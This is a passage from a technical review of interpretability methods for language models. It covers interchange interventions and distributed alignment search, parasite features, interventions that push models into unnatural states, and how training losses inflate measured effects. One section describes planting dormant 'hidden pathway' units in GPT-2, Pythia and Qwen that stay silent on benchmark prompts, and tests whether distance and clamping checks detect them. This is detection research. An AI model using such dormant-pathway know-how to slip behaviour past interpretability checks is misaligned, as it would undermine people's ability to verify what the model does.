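Testing pairs of sentences that call for no change can expose some parasites. Using sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the subject's topic (food or entertainment) control whether Llama called the sentiment positive or negative. Copying between sentences on different topics multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37. Copying between sentences on the same topic should have changed nothing, but it shifted the odds by a factor of about 4.

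### How parasites differ from the earlier illusion

In the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023, the steering part is dormant on ordinary inputs and the informative part has no effect on the output. A parasite feature can occur without either condition, because the model can regularly use both directions while the map supplies only the connection between them. For example, English sentences constantly move states along the direction for verb number, and the model may use a subject's gender to choose a pronoun. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the illusion as a special case of parasite features.

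This makes parasites harder to detect. Removing the null-space part of the learned direction may have no effect, because a parasite may not have one. Makelov and colleagues recommended searching in the residual stream, where no information can bypass the intervention at that position, but all the parasites above were there. The altered state may also resemble one that the host reaches on other inputs, so a check for unusual states could miss it.

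Parasites also weaken the reply by Wu and colleagues. The addition maps were trained on 34,400 pairs, tested on different problems and scored far above 4%, yet they made the carry add 7 as readily as 10. This result does not fully apply to DAS with rotations, the method Wu and colleagues were defending, because rotations failed on the carry and the evidence that they find parasites in practice comes from changes in odds rather than high accuracy.

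The independence conditions are easiest to apply in the cases where they matter least, such as when anyone who knows English can see that gender should not determine the number of a verb. But a carry and an increase of ten are supposed to be related, so independence in the data cannot identify the parasite. The researcher has to find out whether this particular model connects them, which is what the interchange was meant to determine.

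## Interventions that put the model in unnatural states

Sutter and colleagues' parasite features can act through directions the host uses all the time. Many other interventions put the host in states it never reaches on real inputs, and later layers may respond to these states in ways they never do to ordinary text.

### How interventions leave the natural states

A natural state is one that the host reaches on some real input. Taken strictly, this definition makes almost every steered state unnatural, because there are only countably many prompts and so the natural states are scattered points in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, for a model with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, a state steered with a difference-of-means vector has probability zero of matching the state of any prompt.

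They also looked for matching prompts in three small models, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its states by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token on steered ones. The nearest match was usually the token already in the prompt, so steering had not made the states resemble those of some other prompt.

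This definition is too strict for judging interventions, since a change in the tenth decimal place would make a state unnatural. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the natural states as filling a region. If an intervention is meant to produce output class K, the paper calls the new state divergent when it lies outside the region that natural states of class K occupy.

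Even an interchange can produce a state outside this region. Suppose the states of one class fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). If the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), copying the source's first number into the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the copied coordinates avoids this. In language models, they found that mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and distributed alignment search (DAS) all produced states further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

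Strong interventions also damage the output. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and weight edits. As strength increased, the host's preference for the target concept first rose proportionally, then levelled off, while its ability to give a valid answer fell. They attribute the fall to the host's internal states leaving the region they normally occupy. Their evidence is that a formula based on this assumption fits the curves well (R² was mostly above 0.95), but the formula has eight or nine adjustable parameters, so the good fit is weak support.

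Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on one billion states from a Llama model. Adding noise to a steered state and then removing it with the diffusion model moves the state back towards the natural region. This made steered text more fluent for the same amount of the target concept, which suggests that unnatural states caused some of the loss of fluency.

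The size of the shift in the model's state does not determine its effect on the output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing one feature and suppressing several changed the state's length and direction by almost the same amount, but one produced irrelevant sentences about strategy and the other produced placeholder text.

### Changes that later layers ignore

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the computation that follows. For a single weight matrix, this means a change in its null space. For a longer computation ψ, such as all the remaining layers, they define the behavioural null space over a set of states X as

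N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

For example, suppose a state has two numbers that rise and fall together, and the later layers use only the sign of the second. If the base state is (5, 5) and the source state is (1, 1), copying the second number from the source into the base gives (5, 1). The model never produces this combination on its own, but its output is the same as for (5, 5) because the second number is still positive.

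Whether a divergence is a problem depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out by the final layer may still alter the layers in between, which could mislead someone studying those layers. An unnatural state doesn't weaken the claim that an output is reachable, because that claim requires only that some change produces the output.

### Hidden pathways and dormant behaviour

A divergence is pernicious if it undermines the claim the experiment was meant to support. Grant and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. An unnatural state may activate a hidden pathway, a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural states but affects the output under intervention. It may also cause a dormant change in behaviour, which appears only in contexts the researcher did not test.

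Their example of a hidden pathway is a network that takes a state of four numbers and computes three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds v to each B state.

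| State | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both B states into A. With B₂, the effect comes from unit 1, which the network also uses for A₁. With B₁, it comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero on every natural state. Someone who looked only at the outputs would count both as successes of the same mechanism.

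Grant and colleagues point out that moving the steered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states removes the success with B₁, and they take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the success. But that mixture is the average A state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network does not classify it as A. The same projection would remove the success with B₂ too, so it does not distinguish the two cases. Switching off unit 3 does distinguish them, because it removes only the success with B₁.

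To show a dormant change, they add a class C and a context value c. Class A now scores unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3, class B always scores 0.25, class C scores unit 3 + c − 1, and A wins ties with B. On natural states, C wins only if c is above 1.25. After steering B₁, unit 3 is 0.5, so C wins if c is above 0.75. A researcher who tested the intervention at c = 0.5 would get A, as intended, but at c = 1 it gives C, which no natural state produces at that value of c.

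A dormant change is in the behavioural null space for the tested contexts but not for all contexts, so it would alter the model's behaviour in some untested context. Ruling out such a change would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

### A loss that pulls states back

Grant and colleagues' proposed remedy is to train the intervention to stay close to natural states. If an interchange should give the state certain variable values, such as "Japan" for the country, they average natural states that already have those values. Writing h* for this average and ĥ for the state after the interchange, they use the counterfactual latent loss

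L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

and add a multiple of it, εL, to the usual DAS loss. In a DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small values of ε brought the states closer to the natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Another version of the loss acts only inside the learned subspaces and replaces the DAS loss. On an artificial task with ten classes, it cut the distance between intervened and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% with both losses. It also transferred better to new classes. Across 30 training runs with different losses, runs whose intervened states were further from natural ones had lower IIA on classes outside the training set (R² = 0.73).

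The loss does not distinguish harmless divergences from pernicious ones, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The choice of target is also questionable, because in their four-number example, h* for class A would be an average state that the network does not classify as A.

### Planting pathways in real models

To test whether a method detects hidden pathways, we need to know which successes use them, and nobody knows this for an ordinary language model. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

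They used two tasks. One was subject-verb agreement, where "The keys near the cabinet" calls for "are". The other, the gender task, was choosing a pronoun after a text such as "The king from Paris said that". A planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to an MLP two or four layers after the site, at the final token position, and u is a fixed direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of those prompts, and the host's answers to them are unchanged. An intervention that pushes x past the threshold switches the unit on. For each natural standard deviation by which x exceeds the threshold, the difference between the two answers' logits changes by about 3.

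Each test configuration had 24 planted units. Three of the four pathway designs, which can be called visible pathways, drive individual neurons outside their natural range. One adds new neurons that are normally silent, another takes over one existing neuron, and the third spreads its effect over 64 existing neurons. The fourth design, which can be called an in-range pathway, spreads the effect over 128 neurons and clips each one to its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

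Because Liu and Chen can switch the planted units off, they can label every intervention by running it with the units on and again with them off. Suppose an interchange should change "he" to "she", and the margin (the logit of "she" minus that of "he") is 2 with the pathways on. If the margin falls to −1 with the pathways off, the host outputs "he", so the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism. If it falls only to 1.5, the host still outputs "she". Liu and Chen also call an intervention pathway-dominated if the planted units supply more than half of the margin. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including some with no planted pathways.

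### Why distance at the site is a poor guide

Liu and Chen tried to detect wrong-mechanism successes by measuring how far each intervened state lies from the natural ones. They tested two measures, the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states (local PCA). They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5.

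On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every kind of pathway. The wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to the natural states than the genuine successes were. Neither distance scored above 0.62 on either task.

Liu and Chen's explanation is that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger push. If so, scores below 0.5 may partly reflect how sensitive they made the planted units, and a less sensitive natural pathway might produce a different pattern. Distance identified pathway-dominated cases better when they included failed interventions, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84, but researchers base their claims on successful interventions.

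Mahalanobis distance, which allows for natural states varying more in some directions than others, was inconsistent, scoring anywhere from 0.28 to 0.82. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) relies on it. The library flags a patched state if this distance is above 2, and labels it pernicious if the patch also has at least a tenth of the original effect. Any successful intervention has a sizeable effect, so this rule would condemn every success that moves the state far enough, whatever its mechanism. (A typical natural state with d numbers has a Mahalanobis distance of about √d, so unless the library rescales the distance, the rule would flag most natural states too.)

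Grant and colleagues suggest testing behaviour as well, by isolating the unnatural part of the new state, adding it to other natural states, and checking whether the output changes. This test did better on visible pathways, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87, but scored only 0.23 to 0.59 on in-range pathways.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, is used to examine what happens after the site. It requires the host and a set of natural prompts, but no labels.

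1. Run the host on the natural prompts. For each answer, record the range of every MLP neuron in the later layers at the final token position, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Make the intervention and record the host's answer and its margin, meaning its lead in logits over the other answer.
3. Repeat the intervention, but force each later neuron into its natural range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer works from inputs that are already clamped.
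4. Divide the loss in margin by the host's median margin on natural prompts. If the margin did not shrink, the score is 0.

If an intervention produces "she" with a margin of 4, clamping reduces the margin to 1, and the median natural margin is 3, the score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. A score of 1 means the out-of-range activity added as much margin as the host normally has for an answer.

This test separates the two successes in the four-number example. Unit 3 is always 0 on natural A states, so clamping removes the success with B₁. With B₂, unit 1 is 0.25, a value that also occurs on natural A states, so clamping changes nothing.

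A combination of values can be unnatural even if each value is in range. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 but always add up to 1 on natural inputs. Clamping would leave (1, 1) unchanged. Liu and Chen therefore also tried moving each layer's activity towards a surface fitted through nearby natural examples before clamping it. In this example, that would change (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). The table shows the range of average AUROCs across models and tasks, counting only successful interventions.

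| Test | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour or local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores on visible pathways are less impressive than they look because the planted pathways do exactly what the test checks for. Clamping newly added neurons sets them to zero, which is almost the same operation that defined the label. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check.

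In-range pathways are the main difficulty. Clamping alone scored no more than 0.70 on the three larger models. The projection helped on both Pythia models (0.73 to 0.85) and on the agreement task in Qwen (0.85), but not on the gender task in Qwen (0.48) or GPT-2 (0.57). Results for individual configurations were also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one on a different GPU, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

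### What trained interventions find

DAS often found the planted pathways when trained on a host that contained them. On the gender task with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes were pathway-dominated, depending on the model and the type of pathway. With in-range pathways, the share was 6% to 25%.

On the agreement task, the share for visible pathways was at most 7% in GPT-2, 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, and 46% to 76% in the two largest models. Liu and Chen suggest that GPT-2 has a strong natural signal for agreement, which would make the search less likely to use a shortcut. A high IIA is therefore not evidence of the host's own mechanism if an easier pathway exists.

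They also kept DAS away from the likely natural mechanism by barring it from the 32 directions along which the states at the site vary most, and from the direction it had found in the unmodified host. On the gender task, this restricted version still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples with visible pathways, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. In four models, it reproduced the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023.

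Penalizing unnatural activity in the later layers, rather than at the site, largely solved the problem for ordinary DAS on GPT-2. The penalty measures how far the activity is from what is natural for the intended answer. For visible pathways on the gender task, it cut the pathway-dominated share from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The search could evidently find a genuine solution, but nothing favored that solution without the penalty.

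The penalty did not fix restricted DAS. It lowered the success rate, in one case from 66% to 17%, but 92% to 100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. Liu and Chen have tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often hidden pathways occur naturally. To estimate that frequency, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted the successes that scored above 1. Their share was at most 0.8% in every model and task for whole-state patching, mean-difference vectors and ordinary DAS.

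Restricted DAS gave different results in different models. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks when it had to avoid only the direction of greatest variation and the usual DAS direction. None of those successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, so a success outside them isn't necessarily an illusion.

In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on the agreement task scored above 1 (49 of 154 when one direction of greatest variation was excluded, and 47 of 155 when four were). All of these high-scoring cases came from the final token at layer 20, where only 2 of ordinary DAS's 808 successes scored above 1. The neurons involved are active on natural prompts, but the intervention pushed them beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because the true mechanism is unknown and clamping can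 exaggerate the effect if later layers react to it.

Despite the low figures for standard interventions, unmodified models could contain many in-range pathways that this check would miss. In hosts with planted pathways, a score above 1 picked out 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. The check also does not measure effects carried by attention or by other token positions, and in the two largest models it covers only about half of the later MLP layers.

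The results also depend on which inputs count as natural. Liu and Chen took their ranges from the same templated prompts they intervened on. A neuron value that never occurs in sentences about kings and cabinets may be common in code or poetry, so some of the Qwen candidates may use activity that is normal for the model on other text. Repeating the test with ranges from a broad sample of text would show how many remain candidates, although wider ranges would also make a hidden pathway easier to miss.

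## How the training objective inflates the measured effect

Suppose an intervention keeps the host in ordinary-looking states and the answer changes as intended. Drawing a conclusion from how far the answer moved still requires the fourth premise, that the size of an effect reflects the host and not the training objective.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) often finds parts of a state that have a larger effect when copied than the whole state does. For example, copying the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 lowered the logit difference more than copying the whole state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz find this puzzling, because one would expect copying part of a state to do no more than copying all of it. They argue that most of the excess comes from the loss, whereas researchers usually take a larger effect as a sign that the method has isolated the variable more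 cleanly.

In the running example, the base review given to the host, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source review has a negative adjective and verb instead. The output measure z is the logit of "terrible" minus the logit of "great", and the total effect T is the change in z when the source review replaces the base. At the readout, whole-state patching changes z by exactly T, because the host computes its output from that state alone. At the same point, copying only one learned direction of the 896-dimensional state changes z by 2.98 T on average. This patch therefore pushes the host much further towards "terrible" than the negative review does.

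Copying the states at every position of one layer also gives exactly T. Patching the whole state at a single position has an effect G, which is often well below T because the other positions still hold the base review.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ = s − h be the difference between the source state and the base state at one site. Let w be the gradient of z, which lists how fast z rises with each number in the state. To first order, copying the whole state changes z by w·Δ. An interchange along a direction d of length one adds d(d·Δ) to the state, so it changes z by

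(w·d)(d·Δ) = dᵀMd, where M = ½(wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ).

The factor d·Δ measures how much of the difference the interchange captures, and w·d measures how strongly the output responds to a change along d. The average effect is the mean of M over many pairs of inputs.

The explanation follows in three steps:

1. Take a full set of perpendicular directions. Their effects add up to the trace of M (the sum of its diagonal entries), which equals w·Δ, the effect of the whole state.
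2. One direction therefore exceeds the whole exactly when the effects of the others add up to a negative number.
3. The largest effect that any one direction can have is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of M, and the direction that reaches it is the matching eigenvector. For a single pair, λ₁ = ½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖). This is more than w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way.

The host and the inputs determine M, which sets the range of possible effects. The training loss determines where in that range the learned direction's effect falls, and a loss that rewards larger effects pushes the direction towards the top eigenvector.

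### A worked example

Suppose a state has two numbers, the inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state raises z by 1. The matrix M has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), trace 1, and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207. Its top eigenvector, d = (0.924, 0.383), lies halfway between Δ and w.

Since d·Δ = 0.924, an interchange along d adds 0.924d = (0.854, 0.354) to the state. This raises z by 0.854 + 0.354 = 1.207. The interchange changes the first number slightly less than the whole-state patch does, but it also changes the second number, which is the same in both inputs.

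The direction perpendicular to d accounts for the rest. An interchange along it adds (0.146, −0.354) and lowers z by 0.207. This drop comes only from undoing a change to the second number that the inputs did not require. The source state contains nothing that lowers the output, so d has not usefully left out any interfering content. If the host stores the variable along (1, 0), the exact direction scores 1 and the less accurate d scores 1.207.

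If the gradient is instead w = (0, 1), the output ignores the first number, and copying the whole state has no effect. An interchange along (1, 1)/√2 still adds (½, ½) and raises z by ½. Makelov and colleagues called this mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction an illusion. The same geometry can therefore produce both a modest excess and an effect where copying the whole state has none.

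### One angle sets the limit

If every pair of inputs contrasts the same two answers, the gradients at the readout share almost exactly one direction. Let θ be the angle between that direction and the average change of the state. The largest effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole state's effect, is then

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

| θ | Largest effect of one direction |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 |
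| 45° | 1.21 |
| 60° | 1.50 |
| 79.7° | 3.30 |
| 85° | 6.24 |

The worked example is the 45° row. In the models that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, the median angle was 79.7°, so most of what changes in the final state does not affect the choice between the two answers. The part's effect can therefore be much larger than the whole state's. As θ approaches 90°, the ratio between them grows without limit, because the whole state's effect shrinks towards zero and the part's does not.

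The average change and the gradient are two directions that each have exactly the same effect as the whole state. In the worked example, these are (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, and both score 1. Every direction strictly between them scores higher. Under the same assumption of one shared gradient direction, learning a larger subspace doesn't change the limit unless the subspace is the whole state.

### What different losses reward

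Tanyel and Ayvaz group methods by what their objectives ask of the effect.

An **effect-seeking objective** always rewards a larger effect. The clearest case is training a direction to maximise the logit difference, and the usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, comes close. If the host gives "terrible" a probability of 60% after reading the source review, a whole-state patch at the readout also gives 60%, which is a loss of 0.51. A direction that raises the probability to 99% has a loss of 0.01, so training favours it, even though the host gives only 60% on the source review.

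A **target-aimed objective**, such as the squared difference between the patch's effect and T, is lowest when the effect equals a chosen size, T. A **representation-only objective** does not depend on the effect. Probes, principal components and differences of class means are in this group because researchers compute them from the states without running the intervention.

Yuntai Bao, Xuhong Zhang and colleagues introduced CDAS in 2026. It keeps DAS's interchange but trains it to reproduce the host's whole next-token distribution on the source input, so going beyond the source run raises the loss. CDAS is not strictly target-aimed, because matching a distribution over the whole vocabulary does not always put the average effect at T.

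### Changing only the loss at the readout

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the readout on 90 tasks, using fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They kept the 1,168 combinations of model and task that had enough test pairs and a clearly positive T. With cross-entropy, the DAS effect exceeded T in 1,103 of these combinations, and its median for each model ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 T. With a squared error aimed at T, training on the same data from the same starting directions produced effects that differed from T by a median of 3.0%. With the CDAS loss, the medians ranged from 0.91 to 1.06 T.

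Training with a loss that targets T predictably gives a score near T. The same host can score 1 or 3 depending only on the loss, so the score alone cannot measure the host. A score near T also doesn't show that training with squared error found the host's own direction, because many directions have the same effect. In the worked example, (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 have the same effect even though they are 45 degrees apart.

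The first-order theory described the readout well. For tasks with two possible answers, the angle predicted the largest effect of one direction with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma 2, which caps its logits. For the movie reviews, the predicted maximum was 3.14 T, and DAS reached 2.98 T. The theory also allows for cases where the effect does not exceed T. In indirect object identification with twenty different names, no single direction works for all the pairs of names, and DAS reached only about 0.2 T. With 16 dimensions, it exceeded T in every model.

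Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether DAS exceeds T because whole-state patching copies things that interfere with the variable. In some tests of verb agreement, for instance, the base has "senators" and the source has "minister", so the noun changes along with its number. If the change of noun counteracted the change in number, a direction that left out the noun would justifiably score higher. But with pairs that differ only in number, such as "senators" and "senator", DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

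Testing on new examples does not remove the excess either. On new *RAVEL* prompts, DAS exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where a direction found on the training pairs could do so. If the angle between the change and the gradient is similar across inputs, a direction that exploits it will generalise. High accuracy on examples outside the training set, the standard Wu and colleagues proposed in the illusion dispute, is therefore weaker evidence about the size of an effect. But the excess often disappeared on sentence constructions or templates unlike those in training, where the median effect fell to 0.45 T in one test and 0.83 T in another.

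The excess also grows with model size. The effect of DAS relative to T rose by a median of 16% to 29% per task from the smallest to the largest of three models in each of the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families. A higher DAS score in a larger model therefore doesn't show that the larger model represents the variable more clearly.

### Excess effects inside the network

Researchers have to measure what the host produces at each site away from the readout. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for 78 tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters, at the last token of each part of the sentence in every second layer. Across all the tasks and models, DAS with cross-entropy significantly exceeded whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T.

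Patching one position can understate what the site contributes, since the host may need a matching change elsewhere. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measured whole-state patching in its best context, either alone or added to a patch that already covers one other part of the sentence, whichever had the larger effect on the training pairs. DAS still had a larger effect at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect in its best context. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these effects off-route. Most are small, with a median of 0.04 T.

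Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. For the verb "cherished" at layer 10, copying the whole state changes the output by 0.09 T, while an interchange along the DAS direction changes it by 0.86 T. An attention head scores each earlier token from that token's state and turns the scores into weights, which determine how much the head draws from each token. If the difference between the two reviews does not affect the verb's score, copying the whole state leaves the verb's weight nearly unchanged. An interchange along a direction between that difference and the gradient of the score can still raise the score, as in the worked example, with the attention score in place of z. The last token then draws more from the verb, including its sentiment.

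To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each intervention with attention frozen, keeping every later attention weight at its value in the unpatched base run. At the verb, the effect of DAS fell from 0.86 to 0.09 T. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 0.58 of the summed excess over whole-state patching. Whole-state patching kept 0.90 of its summed effect, so the host's usual route at these sites depends much less on changes in attention. At the readout, freezing makes no difference because no attention layer follows, and the excess there comes from the final state alone.

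Choosing the right target for the loss is harder inside the network. Training with a squared error toward T produced effects that exceeded those of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 T, nearly as much as training with cross-entropy did (0.11 T), because one site usually carries only part of the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the site's own G as the target for the same loss, the result was close to G. CDAS has a similar problem because it is trained to reproduce the full effect of the source input at a site that may contribute almost nothing. Its effects were off-route at 3,720 of the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect in its best context.

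A direction can also have a larger effect than whole-state patching without any training. Summed over the sites, the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching and the average gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. These sums exclude indirect object identification, where the class of an input does not determine the answer. Training matters because a loss that rewards larger effects will tend to find such a direction.

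Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) captures only part of this excess, because it doesn't measure how far the logits move once the answer has changed. At about half of the sites with an excess, DAS also had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching. At others, both methods got every pair right, so their accuracy could not reflect a difference in effect. The excess may also help explain why Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that IIA with a rotation was higher than the host's own accuracy.

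### CausalGym's ranking

Many conclusions about DAS rest on comparisons of effect size. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction, one of them random, on 29 tests of English grammar. In one test, the base is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and the source has "authors", which calls for "are". The score is the logarithm of the factor by which an interchange raises the odds of the source's answer. For each method, they took the score at the best part of the sentence in each layer and averaged these scores over layers.

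DAS beat the other methods by a wide margin, scoring 10.74 on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, compared with 3.66 for a linear probe and 3.17 for the difference of means. Arora and colleagues concluded that DAS consistently finds the features with the greatest causal effect. But they suspected that much of its advantage came from access to the host's outputs during training, because it also did well when the answers were arbitrary.

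Their appendix includes whole-state patching, so readers can compare each method with what the host produces. The table shows scores for the two smallest models. Its last column covers the host's choice between "ever" and "never" after an unfinished sentence such as "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has".

| Method | Pythia-14m, all tasks | Pythia-31m, all tasks | Pythia-14m, "ever" or "never" |
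|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 5.82 | 5.50 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 2.22 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 1.04 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Whole state | 1.40 | 2.44 | 0.10 |

Pythia-14m gets only 38% of the "ever" or "never" examples right, which is worse than guessing. Copying the whole state barely changes its answer, multiplying the odds by about 1.1, whereas the DAS direction multiplies them by about 245. The host hardly shows the behaviour, so the high score cannot mean that DAS found how the host produces it.

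Across the nine model sizes, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as much as whole-state patching, while the other methods rarely scored higher than whole-state patching. They also found a mistake in the released code that swaps the token positions of the base and source in 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected it and reran those tasks on the five smallest models, the difference of means rose to 0.96–0.98 times the score of whole-state patching, and the probes rose to 0.96–1.00 times. DAS still scored much higher than whole-state patching, with medians of 1.9 to 3.7 times its score.

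DAS therefore still ranks first by effect size, but this doesn't show that it locates grammar better. Probes and differences of means come closer to reproducing what the host does at the site, and a benchmark that ranks methods by effect size will score them lower for it.

Arora and colleagues also used DAS to trace how Pythia-1b decides whether "any" can follow a negated subject, as in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any". They found that information about the negation passes from "No" to "that", then to "has", and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching confirms this path. However, DAS has a large effect at "No" in layers 6 to 8 (1.1 to 1.4 T), where whole-state patching gives at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of that effect. By these layers, the host has mostly moved the information elsewhere, and the learned direction makes later tokens attend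 to "No".

### A sentiment direction above 100%

The other well-known case is a direction for positive and negative sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, trained it with DAS, using the logit difference as the objective. On movie reviews in Pythia-1.4b, the direction scored 109.8%, compared with 71.1% for logistic regression and 73.9% for the difference of means. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the released code patches the direction at every position of one layer. Patching the whole state there scores 100%, so the extra 9.8 points cannot be an effect the host produces at that site.

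Scores above 100% may not be a reliable effect of the objective. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code with three different starting directions, the average score was 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The protocol uses only 22 to 28 test prompts per model and keeps the best layer. None of the seven models they tried had an interval entirely above 100%. The code also trains the direction at the adjective alone, so the loss never acts on the site where the published score comes from. The published figure illustrates the puzzle, but the readout experiments are much better evidence for it.

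Tigges and colleagues also found that, in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from logistic regression and the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.991, while the DAS direction had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with each. They regard all their directions as noisy approximations of a single one. But some of the difference may be systematic, because a loss that rewards a larger logit difference should pull the direction away from the average change of the state and towards the gradient.

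### A check to report with a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports a learned effect should take three further steps:

1. Measure whole-state patching's own effect there, using the site's best context, and give it a confidence interval. At the readout, or when patching every position of a layer, this equals T.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
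3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the host uses the site.

In every case, they also recommend repeating the intervention with attention frozen. For the verb in the movie review, their report looks like this:

| Site | DAS | Whole state, best context | Ratio | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
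| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 T | 0.102 T (0.093 to 0.110) | 8.5 (7.8 to 9.3) | 0.09 T |

The check shows that the host still sends some of the review's sentiment to the answer through the verb at layer 10, but only about an eighth as much as the DAS figure would indicate. On its own, that figure would imply that most of the sentiment takes this route. Most of the DAS effect depends on changing attention.

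The check takes at most five patched runs per test pair, requires no gradients, and works for directions from any method. It would be most useful when a new method scores higher than DAS on a benchmark, since the gain could come from better localisation or from a larger excess.

### Limits of the theory and the check

The theory uses only first-order effects, and it is less accurate inside the network than at the readout. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The predicted ranking of sites by their excess was only moderately accurate, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. These inaccuracies don't affect the counts of sites with an excess, because those counts come from comparing measured effects directly.

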